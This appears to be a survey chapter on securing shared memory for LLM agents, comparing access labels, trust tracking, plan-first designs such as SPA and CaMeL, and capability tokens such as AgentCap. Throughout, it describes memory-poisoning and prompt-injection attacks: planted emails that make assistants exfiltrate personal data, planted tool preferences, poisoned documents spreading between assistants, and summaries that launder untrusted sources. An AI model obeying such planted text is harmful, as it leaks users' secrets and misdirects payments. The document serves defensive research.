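The guarantee holds only if the software correctly identifies the participants, keeps accurate records of sources, and checks reader permissions on every path from the store to the model. If any of these fails, a secret can leak even if the admission rule is correct.

Identity is the most exposed of the three. The resolver may match a mailbox to Ana alone when several people read it, or a phone number may pass to someone new. The software would then apply the rule correctly, but to the wrong people. When the software can detect a fault, such as a missing or conflicting identifier, it can respond in more than one way. Liu tested four policies on seven kinds of identity fault and counted the results before anyone corrected the faults.

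| Policy while an identity is in doubt | Forbidden items exposed | Permitted items lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on regardless | 11 of 13 | 1 of 43 |
| Allow only public items | 0 of 13 | 15 of 43 |
| Quarantine the memory | 0 of 13 | 27 of 43 |
| Show the memory only to the owner | 0 of 13 | 11 of 43 |

Each of the cautious policies prevented every exposure but withheld between a quarter and almost two thirds of the permitted items. The faults were constructed, so the share withheld in practice would depend on how often real identities are in doubt. An organisation with careless account records would either leak memories or withhold many that readers are permitted to see.

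A source record that looks complete but is wrong is more dangerous than one with a visible gap, because the software can suppress a memory when it detects the gap. Suppose the assistant copies part of the pay review into a team spreadsheet and later reads it back. If the software records only the spreadsheet as the source, anyone who can read the spreadsheet can also read the new memory, and that may include Chloe.

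A memory store usually has several read paths, and developers can forget to protect one of them. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) found such a gap in MemClaw, a commercial memory service for groups of agents called fleets. When an agent requested a memory by its identifier, the code checked only that the agent and the memory belonged to the same customer organisation. It did not use the agent's identity, which the service had already established, so an agent without permission to read across fleets could open another fleet's memory. The operators fixed the fault the next day, after which all 36 of the researchers' forbidden requests failed.

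Liu's earlier paper describes an audit of the same kind of problem in a system with a buffer of recent messages, a store of summaries and a knowledge graph, each with its own read path. In the graph, a direct lookup gives the same "not found" reply whether an entry is missing or forbidden, because a different reply for forbidden entries would reveal that they exist. An audit like this covers only the paths the auditors know about, and somebody has to repeat it whenever developers add a path.

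### Designs that also track trust

Liu's labels cover who may read a memory but not how far anyone should rely on it. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, combine both in a memory for several agents working on one task. The software keeps a graph of where each memory came from, and it removes memories that the requesting agent may not read before it ranks the rest. Each remaining memory gets the score

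Score(m, q, a) = s(m, q) × ρ(m, a)

where s is the similarity between memory m and question q, and ρ is the trust in m when agent a asks for it. To calculate ρ, the software multiplies factors for the reliability of the sources and the writer, how often agents have rewritten the information, and whether trusted sources support it. An untrusted source anywhere in the memory's history multiplies ρ by 0.25. A summary of the web page, m3, would therefore need four times the similarity of an otherwise identical trusted memory to rank equally.

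Before an agent acts, the software checks the supporting memories again, with stricter requirements for riskier actions. It blocks a high-risk action if any supporting memory comes from an untrusted source, so it would stop a payment to the account in the supplier's invoice. But it also treats private sources as if they were unreliable, so it ranks memories from them lower and blocks high-risk actions based on them. If Ana asked an agent to enter the raise that the pay review recommends, the software could block the change because the review is private, even though she is allowed to read it and nobody doubts its accuracy.

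MAP-Graph also handles missing permissions less cautiously than Liu's design. A new memory gets the intersection of its sources' reader sets, and if that is empty, only the agent that wrote the memory may read it. But if none of the sources has a recorded reader set, for example because the records were lost, every agent on the task may read the new memory. Liu's software would not create the memory in that case.

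Wang and colleagues tested their design on 2,700 synthetic tasks in which agents had to decide whether to take an action, such as sending a message. The design succeeded on 94.96% of them, counting any safe refusal of an improper action as a success, and no unauthorised read got through. When the researchers turned off the permission filter, success rose to 96.00% and the share of exactly correct decisions rose from 72.70% to 78.63%, because the forbidden memories contained useful context. However, every observed attempt at an unauthorised read then succeeded. The check before each action still kept private content out of the final results, so a developer who measured only results would have chosen the version without access control.

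In Liu's experiment, by contrast, the forbidden items were only distractions. Together, the two experiments suggest that a reader check can raise or lower an agent's performance, depending on whether the forbidden memories would have helped. Wang and colleagues' evidence also comes from a single run with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and they cleared the memory after every task. Their results therefore show how agents share information within a task, but not what happens when memories accumulate over months.

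AgentKernel, Zou and colleagues' proposed operating system for agents, tries to put fewer restrictions on derived memories. A session might include a user's preference, a private email and an untrusted web page, and a new memory that inherited all their restrictions would be both secret and untrusted. AgentKernel divides the session into passages with known sources, finds the passages that support each new memory, and looks for the least restrictive label whose passages still support it. A memory that the customer's service failed on Tuesday could be open to m2's readers, Ben and Chloe, even if the pay review was in the same session.

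This would keep many more memories usable than intersecting the reader sets of everything the model read. But the memory's text still comes from a session that contained the pay review, so a wrong guess about the sources could put a secret in a memory that Chloe may read. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that gets too permissive a label by blurring the boundary between passages. In case that happens, they limit the files and network addresses that the agent's tools may use. Those limits would not help if Chloe asked the assistant a question and it answered from the mislabelled memory.

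## Keeping untrusted memories from steering later actions

A reader set does not protect Ana from the supplier's false invoice, m4, because she is allowed to read it. Because the memory is shared, she may not know where the false details came from. If Ben has the assistant save them on Monday, it can use them to make a payment that Ana requests on Tuesday. She may never have opened the email, and only Ben had a chance to notice anything odd about the sender.

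Memory poisoning is an integrity problem, so the trust level in a label has to deal with it. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) divides such an attack into three steps: the software stores the planted text, a later search returns it, and the agent acts on it. A defence can block any of the three. Storage can also make the agent more likely to follow the text, because memory software puts retrieved memories in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), and models give text there more weight than a tool's output.

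### How well planted memories work

Trojan Hippo Bench is a test built around a simulated email assistant. The attacker can send the user an email but can't write to the memory store or change the user's requests. The user asks the assistant to read the inbox, and the software saves something from the attacker's message. Up to 100 unrelated sessions later, the user asks about tax, health, money, a legal matter or an identity document. The attack succeeds only if the assistant then emails all the personal details in that question to the attacker. Das and colleagues had software refine the emails against each memory system and each defence, then tested the best ones on new questions. (*PerMIT* (2026), which describes a memory system with a confirmation step, uses the same test.)

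After 100 sessions, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the kind of memory, and in 15% to 85% with GPT-5-mini. The success rate did not fall steadily as more sessions passed. The table shows, in percentages, how four defences affected Gemini with two kinds of memory: Mem0, which extracts facts, and a plain search over past conversations. The task figures are averages over seven kinds of ordinary work.

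| Defence | Attacks, Mem0 | Tasks, Mem0 | Attacks, search | Tasks, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 94 | 85 | 99 |
| Save only what the user wrote | 10 | 76 | 5 | 89 |
| Save nothing more in a session that has read untrusted text | 5 | 66 | 5 | 71 |
| Cut each memory to 80 characters | 20 | 79 | 30 | 89 |
| Label memories and block sending | 0 | 65 | 0 | 71 |

The last defence marks everything the assistant saves after reading the inbox. If a session reads the inbox or retrieves a marked memory, the software blocks all outgoing email. This stops the attack whatever the model does, and Das and colleagues prove it for an attack spread over two sessions. But the average of 71% makes the defence look more practical than it is, because the assistant cannot read an email and reply to it in the same session, which is much of what people want from an email assistant.

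Planted memories can also change which tools an agent uses. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who only talks to the agent as an ordinary user would. In a shared store, that could be any colleague or customer. When the attacker planted a preference for a risky tool, agents running on three models chose that tool in 97.2% to 100% of tests. In other tests, a planted memory made them break a required order of steps in 52.8% to 69.4% of cases. Neither happened with harmless memories. When a model summarised the conversation before saving it, the planted preference survived only 61% to 64% of the time, but it still worked whenever it survived.

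Marking an agent's memory as untrusted did little to stop it from following instructions already planted there, in tests by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026). *After the Attacker Leaves* covers five models, tested as agents that keep a memory file and a list of scheduled tasks. The models differed greatly in how often they saved a planted instruction. GPT-5.4 saved one in 8.3% of the memory-file tests, and Qwen3-235B did so in 66.7%. Saved instructions kept working over five later sessions with no steady decline. When the researchers added a marker labeling the saved files as untrusted, agents saved fewer planted instructions. But the marker made them ignore one already in the file in only one of six combinations of model and storage, and a rerun suggested that even this was chance. No agent deleted suspicious entries when told that it could.

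*From Storage to Steering* reports a similar limit. It tested separating developers' rules from users' preferences and telling the model that the rules come first. In three combinations of model and agent software, the model then chose the risky tool less than 10% of the time, but in the other three the rate stayed between 58% and 100%. A model can therefore disregard a trust level that it receives only as text, so software has to enforce it.

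### Spread through shared documents

Giving each agent a separate memory store doesn't fully contain a false memory, because agents can pass it on through the documents they write. *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* (2026) describes simulated workplaces and households in which each person has an assistant with a private memory. The assistants can't contact one another, but their users exchange files. An assistant reads a poisoned file, saves the attacker's goal, and later includes it in an unrelated document that it writes for its user. A colleague's assistant reads that document, and the cycle repeats.

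In three simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned files at the start, the attacker's goal reached the memories of 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, and 90% to 100% of those running on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In 36 smaller simulations that each began with one poisoned file, the average was between 38% and 98%, depending on the model. Clearing one assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak, because the files remain. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps in a simulation that lasted at most 60.

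In the main attack, infected assistants sent each new document to a service run by the attacker, which inserted a fresh copy of the planted text. Blocking uploads to unapproved addresses would stop this version. The researchers needed 4,002 development runs to find an attack that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, and they abandoned the search for Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. The abandoned search is weak evidence that Grok is immune, but it suggests that the attack still takes substantial effort to develop.

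### When a summary hides its source

A trust level is useful only while it stays attached to the information, and summarising can remove it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao et al., 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells the agent to resume a certain workflow whenever it sets up a monitor. The agent's memory system rewrites this as a note about the user's own workflow. The rewriting removes the suspicious wording and any sign that a stranger wrote it, but keeps the instruction.

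The same thing could happen to the invoice. The supplier's email asks the company to use a new bank account, and the memory system saves "the company pays this supplier at account X". A filter would not flag that sentence. It now looks like a record of what the company does, and if Ana asks where the number came from, the assistant may honestly tell her that it was in the company's records.

Xu and colleagues found that laundering can be common even when few attacks succeed. In one set of tests based on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, the small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote memories that made outside text look like user history, or something equally authoritative, in 99.0% of attack cases. Only 8.3% of the cases led to a forbidden action, so counting only successful attacks would have missed most of the laundering.

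Tone can pass through a summary too. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), one agent in a discussion was hostile, and a model kept a running summary for the others. Every summary passed a toxicity filter, yet agents that used the summaries became more hostile than agents in matched, polite discussions, by 0.140 on the filter's scale from 0 to 1. Rewriting the finished summaries reduced the gap only to 0.086, while removing hostile messages before the model summarised them reduced it to 0.0004. The experiment tested tone rather than payments, but where the fix is applied matters for both, because the source of a text is hard to recover from its wording once a model has rewritten it.

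Before a model rewrites information, software has to record where that information came from, and it must then apply the original's restrictions to the rewritten version. The label policy in Trojan Hippo Bench depends on this tracking. The guarantee given by Das and colleagues does not cover an agent that copies marked text into an unmarked memory.

### One plan for each request

Girrens and Wang built SPA so that the model choosing the actions never reads stored text at all. For each request, the system goes through five steps:

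1. The software gives a planner, which is a language model, the user's request, a list of tools, and short descriptions of results saved from earlier requests. It withholds the results themselves and their labels.
2. The planner writes one complete plan. A plan can contain six kinds of step: fetch a saved result, call a tool, question a quarantined model (one with no tools), show something to the user, choose between two branches, or repeat some steps for each item in a list.
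3. A fixed program checks that the plan is well formed. It then works out the label of every value in the plan and compares it with what each tool accepts.
4. If the plan passes, an interpreter runs it exactly as written. The interpreter can't add, remove or reorder steps.
5. The software saves each new result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description for future planners.

The planning language has no arithmetic or general-purpose code, so the plan shows exactly which values go into each step. This lets the checker find every flow before anything runs. If any step fails, the request ends without a retry.

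A planner has to know what is in memory before it can use it, but reading the memory would expose the planner to planted instructions, so it relies on the descriptions instead. SPA's planner writes each description as part of the plan, before any tool has fetched the result. It records what the result is for and what it will represent, and the software adds the format and the original request. An attacker who controls the invoice can choose the account number but can't write any part of its description.

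### Paying the invoice

On Monday, the plan for Ben's request might be to search his mail for the invoice and ask the quarantined model for the account number and the amount. The software saves the answer with its source's label, ({Ana, Ben}, untrusted). The planner might describe the saved answer as "account number and amount due from the supplier's invoice".

On Tuesday, Ana asks the assistant to pay that invoice. The planner recognises the description and writes a plan with two steps, one to fetch the saved result and one to call the payment tool with the account number and amount. The checker then combines the trust levels of everything the payment depends on, starting with Ana's request:

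min(trusted, untrusted, untrusted) = untrusted

If the payment tool accepts only trusted inputs, the checker rejects the plan and blocks the payment. It would also reject the plan if the invoice were genuine, so Ana couldn't pay her supplier even though the planner had interpreted her request correctly and chosen the right steps.

If the company let the payment tool accept untrusted inputs, the plan would pass and the thief would get the money. Ana could instead type the account number into her request. SPA gives values in a request the same label as the request, so the payment would go through. But if she had copied the number from the false invoice without checking it, SPA would label it trusted merely because she typed it.

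Girrens and Wang suggest more selective rules for future systems, such as separate labels for each field and separate requirements for each tool argument. The company might then accept the invoice amount, up to a limit, but require the account number to come from its own supplier list. They also suggest approvals that raise the trust level of a single value after an explicit check.

### What SPA's tests measured

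AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, so Girrens and Wang made a multi-query version, AgentDojo-MQ. They marked by hand which parts of each of the 97 tasks depend on earlier parts, then split each task into two to five requests at those points. A later request may need something the agent saved during an earlier one. They ran both versions with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, against an attacker who knows the correct sequence of tools for the attack's goal.

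| Set-up | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo-MQ tasks | AgentDojo-MQ attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA without label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| SPA with label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| SPA without label checks, with saved values shown to the planner | n/a | n/a | 65.9% | 0.6% |

In the ordinary version, label checks prevented four successful attacks in 949 runs, all in the banking tasks, and reduced useful work by 24 percentage points. The checker stopped about 53% of all runs, usually because text from an untrusted tool was about to go into a tool that required more trust. In the multi-request version, the rate of successful attacks fell from 0.3% to 0.2% (about two of 949 runs). In two of the runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks, the checker had already rejected the plan, so the real rate may well be zero.

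In these results, label checks bring little benefit for their drawbacks, mostly because planning first had left so few attacks for them to stop. When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, their label-tracking system, 152 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against the basic agent with no checks. They used a different model, so the comparison is loose. Still, a planted instruction is unlikely to do much if the agent has fixed its plan before reading it.

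The attack was also badly suited to the question because it plants instructions for the agent to follow, which Girrens and Wang acknowledge only weakly tests delayed poisoning. Even when they showed saved values to later planners, the exposure SPA is meant to avoid, attacks succeeded in just 0.6% of runs. Planning first does nothing against a false account number, which contains no instruction, but a label check would stop it. A benchmark full of false account numbers would therefore probably have made the checks look far more valuable. For the invoice, the protection follows from the rule, and the low attack rates add almost no evidence.

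The tests give better evidence on whether a planner can work from descriptions of stored values. When an earlier request had saved the needed result, later plans fetched it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. If missing results count as failures, the rates fall to 80.1% and 73.4%. Showing the planner the actual values raised task completion by only 3.4 percentage points. Keeping stored text away from the planner therefore reduces task completion only slightly, at least on these tasks, and most of the reduction under SPA comes from preventing outside information from deciding anything.

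### Tying authority to a recorded source

Other designs try to recover some of that lost usefulness by allowing an untrusted memory to support an action under stated conditions. Xu, Xiao and colleagues propose a non-amplification firewall. Its rule is that rewriting information must never increase its authority. If q is one claim in a memory, such as a bank account number, then

authority(q) ≤ the lowest authority of any source that supports q

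The firewall has six levels of authority. From lowest to highest, they are unknown sources, external sources, trusted tools, the user's history, information the user has confirmed, and the system's own rules. The software records each memory's level separately from its text, so the words "confirmed by the user" in a planted note do not raise the note's level. When the agent proposes an action, the firewall finds the memories that support the action's arguments and compares their authority with the action's risk. External information is enough for reading, but purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects need information that the user has confirmed.

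Labeling each claim separately is less restrictive than giving one label to everything the model has read. Suppose a memory combines Ana's habit of paying on Fridays with the account number from m4. The habit keeps the authority of Ana's history, but the account number has only the authority of an external email. The payment waits until Ana confirms the account, and the record of her confirmation applies only to her, that account and that class of action.

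In the tests with intact records, the firewall let no forbidden high-risk action through. Without a defence, memories written by Qwen2.5-14B caused such an action in 93.3% of the synthetic attack cases. The firewall also let every permitted action through in the main comparison. When the researchers added 20 distracting memories to each case, 79.4% of permitted actions went through if the search returned ten memories and 99.0% if it returned 20, because the narrower search more often missed the confirmed memory that the action needed. The researchers supplied a recorded confirmation for every permitted action, so the results don't show how often real users would have to confirm something, or how soon they would start clicking without reading. In the tested version, a confirmation was a yes or no, with no limit on time or amount.

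The firewall depends heavily on its records. When a fifth of the source records were missing, it still blocked every attack, but permitted actions succeeded only 81.4% of the time. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks got through, and when they marked 10% of actions as less risky than they were, 11.2% got through. The guarantee does not cover cases where an attacker tricks a user into giving a genuine confirmation. The firewall can also miss influence that does not appear in the action's arguments. For example, a planted note saying that one confirmed supplier has closed might lead the agent to order from another, and the firewall would check only the second supplier's confirmed details.

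*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a related design called origin-bound authority. When the software saves a memory, it fixes what the memory may be used for, according to the channel it came through. Information from the user or a trusted tool may support actions, the agent's own notes may only inform its answers, and outside text may not support actions. The same restriction applies to anything derived from outside text, including the agent's summaries and the output of a trusted tool that merely repeats what an attacker fed into it.

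An untrusted value can still lead to an action if at least two independent, trusted sources support it. For the invoice, these might be the company's supplier register and a confirmation service run by the bank. Ten emails with the same account number would not count, because none is trusted. Without two such sources, Ana has to approve the payment, and her approval is valid once, only for that tool, account and amount. If the account changes after she approves, the approval lapses.

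Louck checked the rule with software that explores every possible state of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. None of the 3,270 reachable states contained a forbidden action. A rule that judged memories by their wording, or by links that an attacker could break, allowed a forbidden action. A further argument extends the result to any number of memories and sessions, but part of it was done by hand. The proof also assumes that the software has identified every channel correctly.

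The experiments compared origin-bound authority with other kinds of defence on eight models. "Laundered" attacks hid the source using a summary, a trusted tool or several planted items that seemed to agree. In the permitted actions, trusted sources supported the outside information.

| Rule for allowing an action | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
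| No defence | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Judge the memory's content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Follow links to the memory's sources | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Track labels within one session only | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Louck wrote all the rival defences, and the one in the fourth row is especially easy to beat. It represents systems such as FIDES and the capability-based CaMeL, and it treats everything already in memory as clean. SPA and the label policy in Trojan Hippo Bench save labels along with memories, so they would not fail for that reason. The third row, which Louck modelled on the system in *MemLineage*, is the more useful comparison.

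By Louck's account, *MemLineage* also keeps labels across sessions and controls sensitive actions, but it decides whether to allow an action by following a memory's links back to its sources. It blocks the action if a link to an untrusted source survives, but if a summary breaks that link, it treats the memory as trusted. Louck also tested, on three models, a stricter version that refused any action whose sources were unclear. The success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to 0%, but the rate for legitimate actions with unclear sources also fell, from 100% to 0%. Attacks that a trusted tool had repeated still succeeded 74% of the time, because their links led to a source that really was trusted. These figures are for Louck's imitation of *MemLineage*, and the original system may do better.

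Origin-bound authority also has gaps. An attacker who controls two independent trusted sources can defeat it, and 67% of such attacks succeeded in a test. Two sources that look independent may copy from the same database, so the software needs to know where each gets its information. Nobody has measured how often a routine payment has two suitable sources, and when one doesn't, the company has to go back to asking Ana. Untrusted memories can still affect what the assistant tells people. If the thief's account number appears in an answer and Ana makes the transfer herself at the bank, rules about the agent's actions don't apply.

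### Whose word counts as trusted

All these designs refer to "the user", but a shared store has several users. SPA treats the user's request as trusted and was tested with one user at a time. Xu, Xiao and colleagues did not test memory shared between customers or the transfer of authority between agents, and Louck leaves memory shared between agents out of scope. There has therefore been little direct testing of cases where a memory saved in Ben's session on Monday steers what an agent does for Ana on Tuesday.

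It is not obvious how to extend the rules to shared memory. Louck counts a message from another user as outside text. In the company's store, Ben's report of the outage, m2, would then be untrusted whenever the assistant worked for Chloe, and she would need to confirm it before the assistant restarted the customer's server based on it. That would lose much of the benefit of sharing. If the company instead trusted everything its staff wrote, any employee could plant the kind of preference that took over agents' choice of tools in *From Storage to Steering*, and an attacker could do the same with just one employee's login.

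In most workplaces, whether people trust a colleague's information depends on the subject. Chloe would take Ben's word that a customer called about an outage, but probably not his word on how to repair the server. A single trust level for each memory can't express that difference. Expressing it would require a separate rule for each kind of action, stating whose information may determine it, and somebody would have to write those rules and update them as people changed jobs.

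## Capability-based access to memory and tools

Capabilities restrict which resources an agent can access, whereas labels restrict what happens to a memory once an agent has it. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants a set of rights to it. An agent that holds a capability to read m2, the outage report, can read it, but without one it cannot even request the report. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Dennis and Van Horn, who proposed it in 1966.

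### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy described the incident that convinced him capabilities were necessary. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in SYSX, where it saved usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One user named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

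The compiler was allowed to write in SYSX, and users were allowed to choose an output file. The compiler had authority from both its user and its owner, but nothing in its request showed which authority it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a reference to the output file, so a user who has no reference to the billing file cannot pass it to the compiler as the output file.

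In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) trace the problem to the separation of names from permissions. Under an access list, a program can name any file, and the system then decides whether to open it. They call authority ambient when a program exercises it without selecting it. In an object-capability system, a reference both names a resource and grants permission to use it. A component can pass a reference to another component only if the sender already has access to both the resource and the recipient.

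Miller and colleagues also point out that access lists usually name people, while capability systems can give each running program its own rights. Ben's assistant could then have access only to m2 while it drafts a message to Chloe, even though Ben may read all four memories.

### Agents with all their users' rights

An agent that runs under Ben's login has ambient authority. Every search it runs and every message it sends carries all of Ben's permissions, whether the instruction came from Ben or from a sentence hidden in the web page, m3. A memory service can be a confused deputy too. Margalit and colleagues found a fault in MemClaw in which an agent supplied a memory's identifier and the service used its own authority to open the memory, much as the compiler did with the billing file.

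*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three widely available toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let developers limit which tools or operations an agent has, but by default none checks whether a call is allowed with the specific values it contains. They may check that an account number has the right format, but an attacker's account number would pass that check. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's standard code changed the payout account to the attacker's.

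The audit doesn't show how many working agents are exposed, because developers can add the missing check. But models do attempt such calls. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with planted text that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a fixed program that checks each call against lists that the operator writes and keeps out of the model's reach. It refuses calls that use unlisted tools or unapproved values, exceed a ceiling on amounts, or lack a required key for preventing duplicates. It stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. An earlier version let through a payment whose amount was the special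 value "not a number", because that value never counts as greater than the ceiling.

For the supplier's invoice, m4, ScopeGate would refuse the thief's account and allow an account on the company's approved list. This is more useful than blocking every account number that came from outside, but someone has to keep the list current as suppliers change banks.

### Three things called capabilities

Writers on agent security now use the word "capability" for quite different mechanisms. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes AgentCap, a system that issues signed tokens. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which attaches a record to each piece of data.

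| What "capability" means | What it belongs to | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| An unforgeable reference, as Hardy proposed | A running program | What the program can reach |
| A signed token, as in AgentCap | One agent in one session | Which tool calls a gateway forwards |
| A record of sources and readers, as in CaMeL | A piece of data | Which tool calls may use the data |

CaMeL's record can only restrict what happens to the data, so it works more like a label than like a reference or a token, which gives its holder access.

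References and tokens also resist forgery in different ways. An operating system or programming language can keep references apart from ordinary data, so a program can't make one up. A token is text, which anyone can copy. Its signature shows only that nobody has altered it, so something else has to check who is presenting it.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) applies the idea to passwords and keys. The agent never sees the secret. It gets a handle for one kind of request, and a trusted local program, the broker, uses the secret to make the request. For a web service, the handle can fix the address, the type of request and the format of the request's contents. The handle works only in the session and connection for which the broker issued it.

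This would help with the problem So and colleagues studied, in which agents used other people's logins from a shared memory. An agent that never receives a login can't save one, and a handle it saved wouldn't work in a colleague's later session. But the agent could still put the pay review into a text field of a permitted request, because the broker controls how the agent uses the key but has no rule about where the rest of the text came from.

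### A one-hour reference to the outage report

In AgentCap, the model proposes a tool call and states its purpose. A policy engine then decides whether to issue a token for the call. It issues one only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system has not suspended the agent.
- The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
- Protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, have acceptable sources.
- The policy permits the stated purpose for that tool.
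- The agent's trust score, which falls when its calls are refused, is high enough.
- The agent holds valid tokens for any steps that must come first.
- The new token would not give the agent a forbidden combination of rights.

The token specifies the agent, session, action, resource and purpose. It also contains the issue and expiry times, the number of calls allowed, the trust score, the prerequisites, the forbidden combinations and a reference to the audit record. The engine signs all of these fields.

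The agent sends the token with the tool call to a separate gateway. The gateway checks the token's signature, expiry and remaining calls, whether it has been revoked, and whether it matches the agent, action and resource in the request. It forwards the call only if every check passes. The model states its own purpose, so an attacker may influence that statement, but the agent can't use a token issued for one purpose for another.

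An agent may pass some of its authority to a helper in the same session if the policy allows delegation between their types. Let *a* be the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls, *e* the expiry time, and *d* the number of further times that a holder may pass the authority on. With primes marking the helper's token, the rule is

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

These relations are transitive, so no token in a chain can exceed the first. Because *d* decreases at every step, the chain must end.

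Suppose Chloe's agent wants a helper to compare the outage with earlier ones. At 9:30 it gives the helper permission to read m2 for an hour:

| Field | Chloe's agent | Helper |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Read | Read |
| Resource | m2 | m2 |
| Expires | 12:00 | 10:30 |
| Calls allowed | 20 | 5 |
| Further delegations | 1 | 0 |

If m2 contains a planted instruction to open the pay review and the helper follows it, the gateway refuses the request because the helper's token names a different resource. The gateway also refuses any attempt to change m2, a sixth read, any read after 10:30, and any use of a copied token by another agent. If the first token had expired at 10:00, the helper's token would have had to expire by 10:00 too.

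The example works only because Chloe's agent already had a read token for m2 alone. The rule keeps the action and resource fixed, so the agent couldn't have made a read-only token for m2 from one that allowed reading and writing m2, or reading every memory Chloe may see. The company would need a catalogue entry for each memory, or for each group of memories with the same readers. The inequalities also compare each helper with its parent separately, so on their own they would let Chloe's agent give ten helpers 20 reads each.

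An hour is also long by AgentCap's standards. The published sample policy for a bank gives a payment token 30 seconds and one use.

### How AgentCap performed

AgentCap reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo prompt-injection benchmark from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4, and from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o. In runs without attacks, task completion fell by 7.2 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.1 with GPT-4o. On InjecAgent, a second injection benchmark, the attack success rate again fell to zero with GPT-5.4, but 8.6% of attacks succeeded with GPT-4o. Some of the successful attacks needed only a written answer, which a check on tool calls can't stop. Others used an argument or data field that the policy had left unprotected.

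These are good results for a modest loss of usefulness, but they don't show how much the tokens contributed, because AgentCap also checks whether a protected argument came only from untrusted text. This check is a form of information-flow control, and it would stop a payment to the account in m4 unless a trusted source also contained the account number. In a smaller test of the tokens themselves, the software refused all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session.

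Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave the tracking of sources through persistent memory to future work. If Ben's agent saves an account number from an email on Monday, Ana's agent needs a record of that source when it reads the number on Tuesday. A policy that treats everything from memory as untrusted would also reject an account number that Ana had checked and saved herself.

An attacker who can't redirect Ana's payment might still be able to use the trust score to stop her from making any payments. With the default settings, one refused call lowers an agent's score from 0.8 to 0.56. The sample banking policy requires 0.8 for payments, and by the published formula the agent needs 79 normal calls to regain that score.

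### CaMeL's plans and records

CaMeL begins with a plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that a privileged model sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before any tool has returned outside text. If Ben asks the assistant to tell Chloe about the outage, the program might be:

```
notes = search_memory("customer outage")
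summary = query_ai_assistant(f"Summarise the outage: {notes}", str)
send_direct_message("Chloe", summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The second line uses a quarantined model, so text hidden in the notes can't add another line to the program.

That protects the plan but not the values in it. If the program had used the quarantined model to find Chloe's address in the notes, an attacker might have supplied a different one. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the call, its arguments and their records, then allows or blocks the call. If the search also returned the pay review, a policy that compared recipients with permitted readers would block sending the summary to Chloe.

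The refusal comes at the last step, after the agent has done the rest of the work. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that examines every path through the plan before anything runs. For instance, it can verify that a plan never disconnects a computer without first getting approval. If the plan fails the check, the planner receives the offending path to repair. The check can't settle the question about Chloe in advance, because the readers of the summary depend on what the search finds.

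According to figures that Odersky and colleagues reproduce, none of 963 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one succeeded with OpenAI's o4-mini. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on the setting.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a later benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life that an agent can't fully plan in advance. For example, a web page may include an instruction to log in before paying, which the agent has to follow to finish the job. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks without a defence, but none of the four models tested with CaMeL completed any. The attack success rate with CaMeL was also zero, which isn't a meaningful success because the agents completed no tasks.

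Li and colleagues blame the fixed plan. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need planning along the way, so the older benchmark hardly tested this weakness. (Costa and colleagues, using a different criterion, counted more.)

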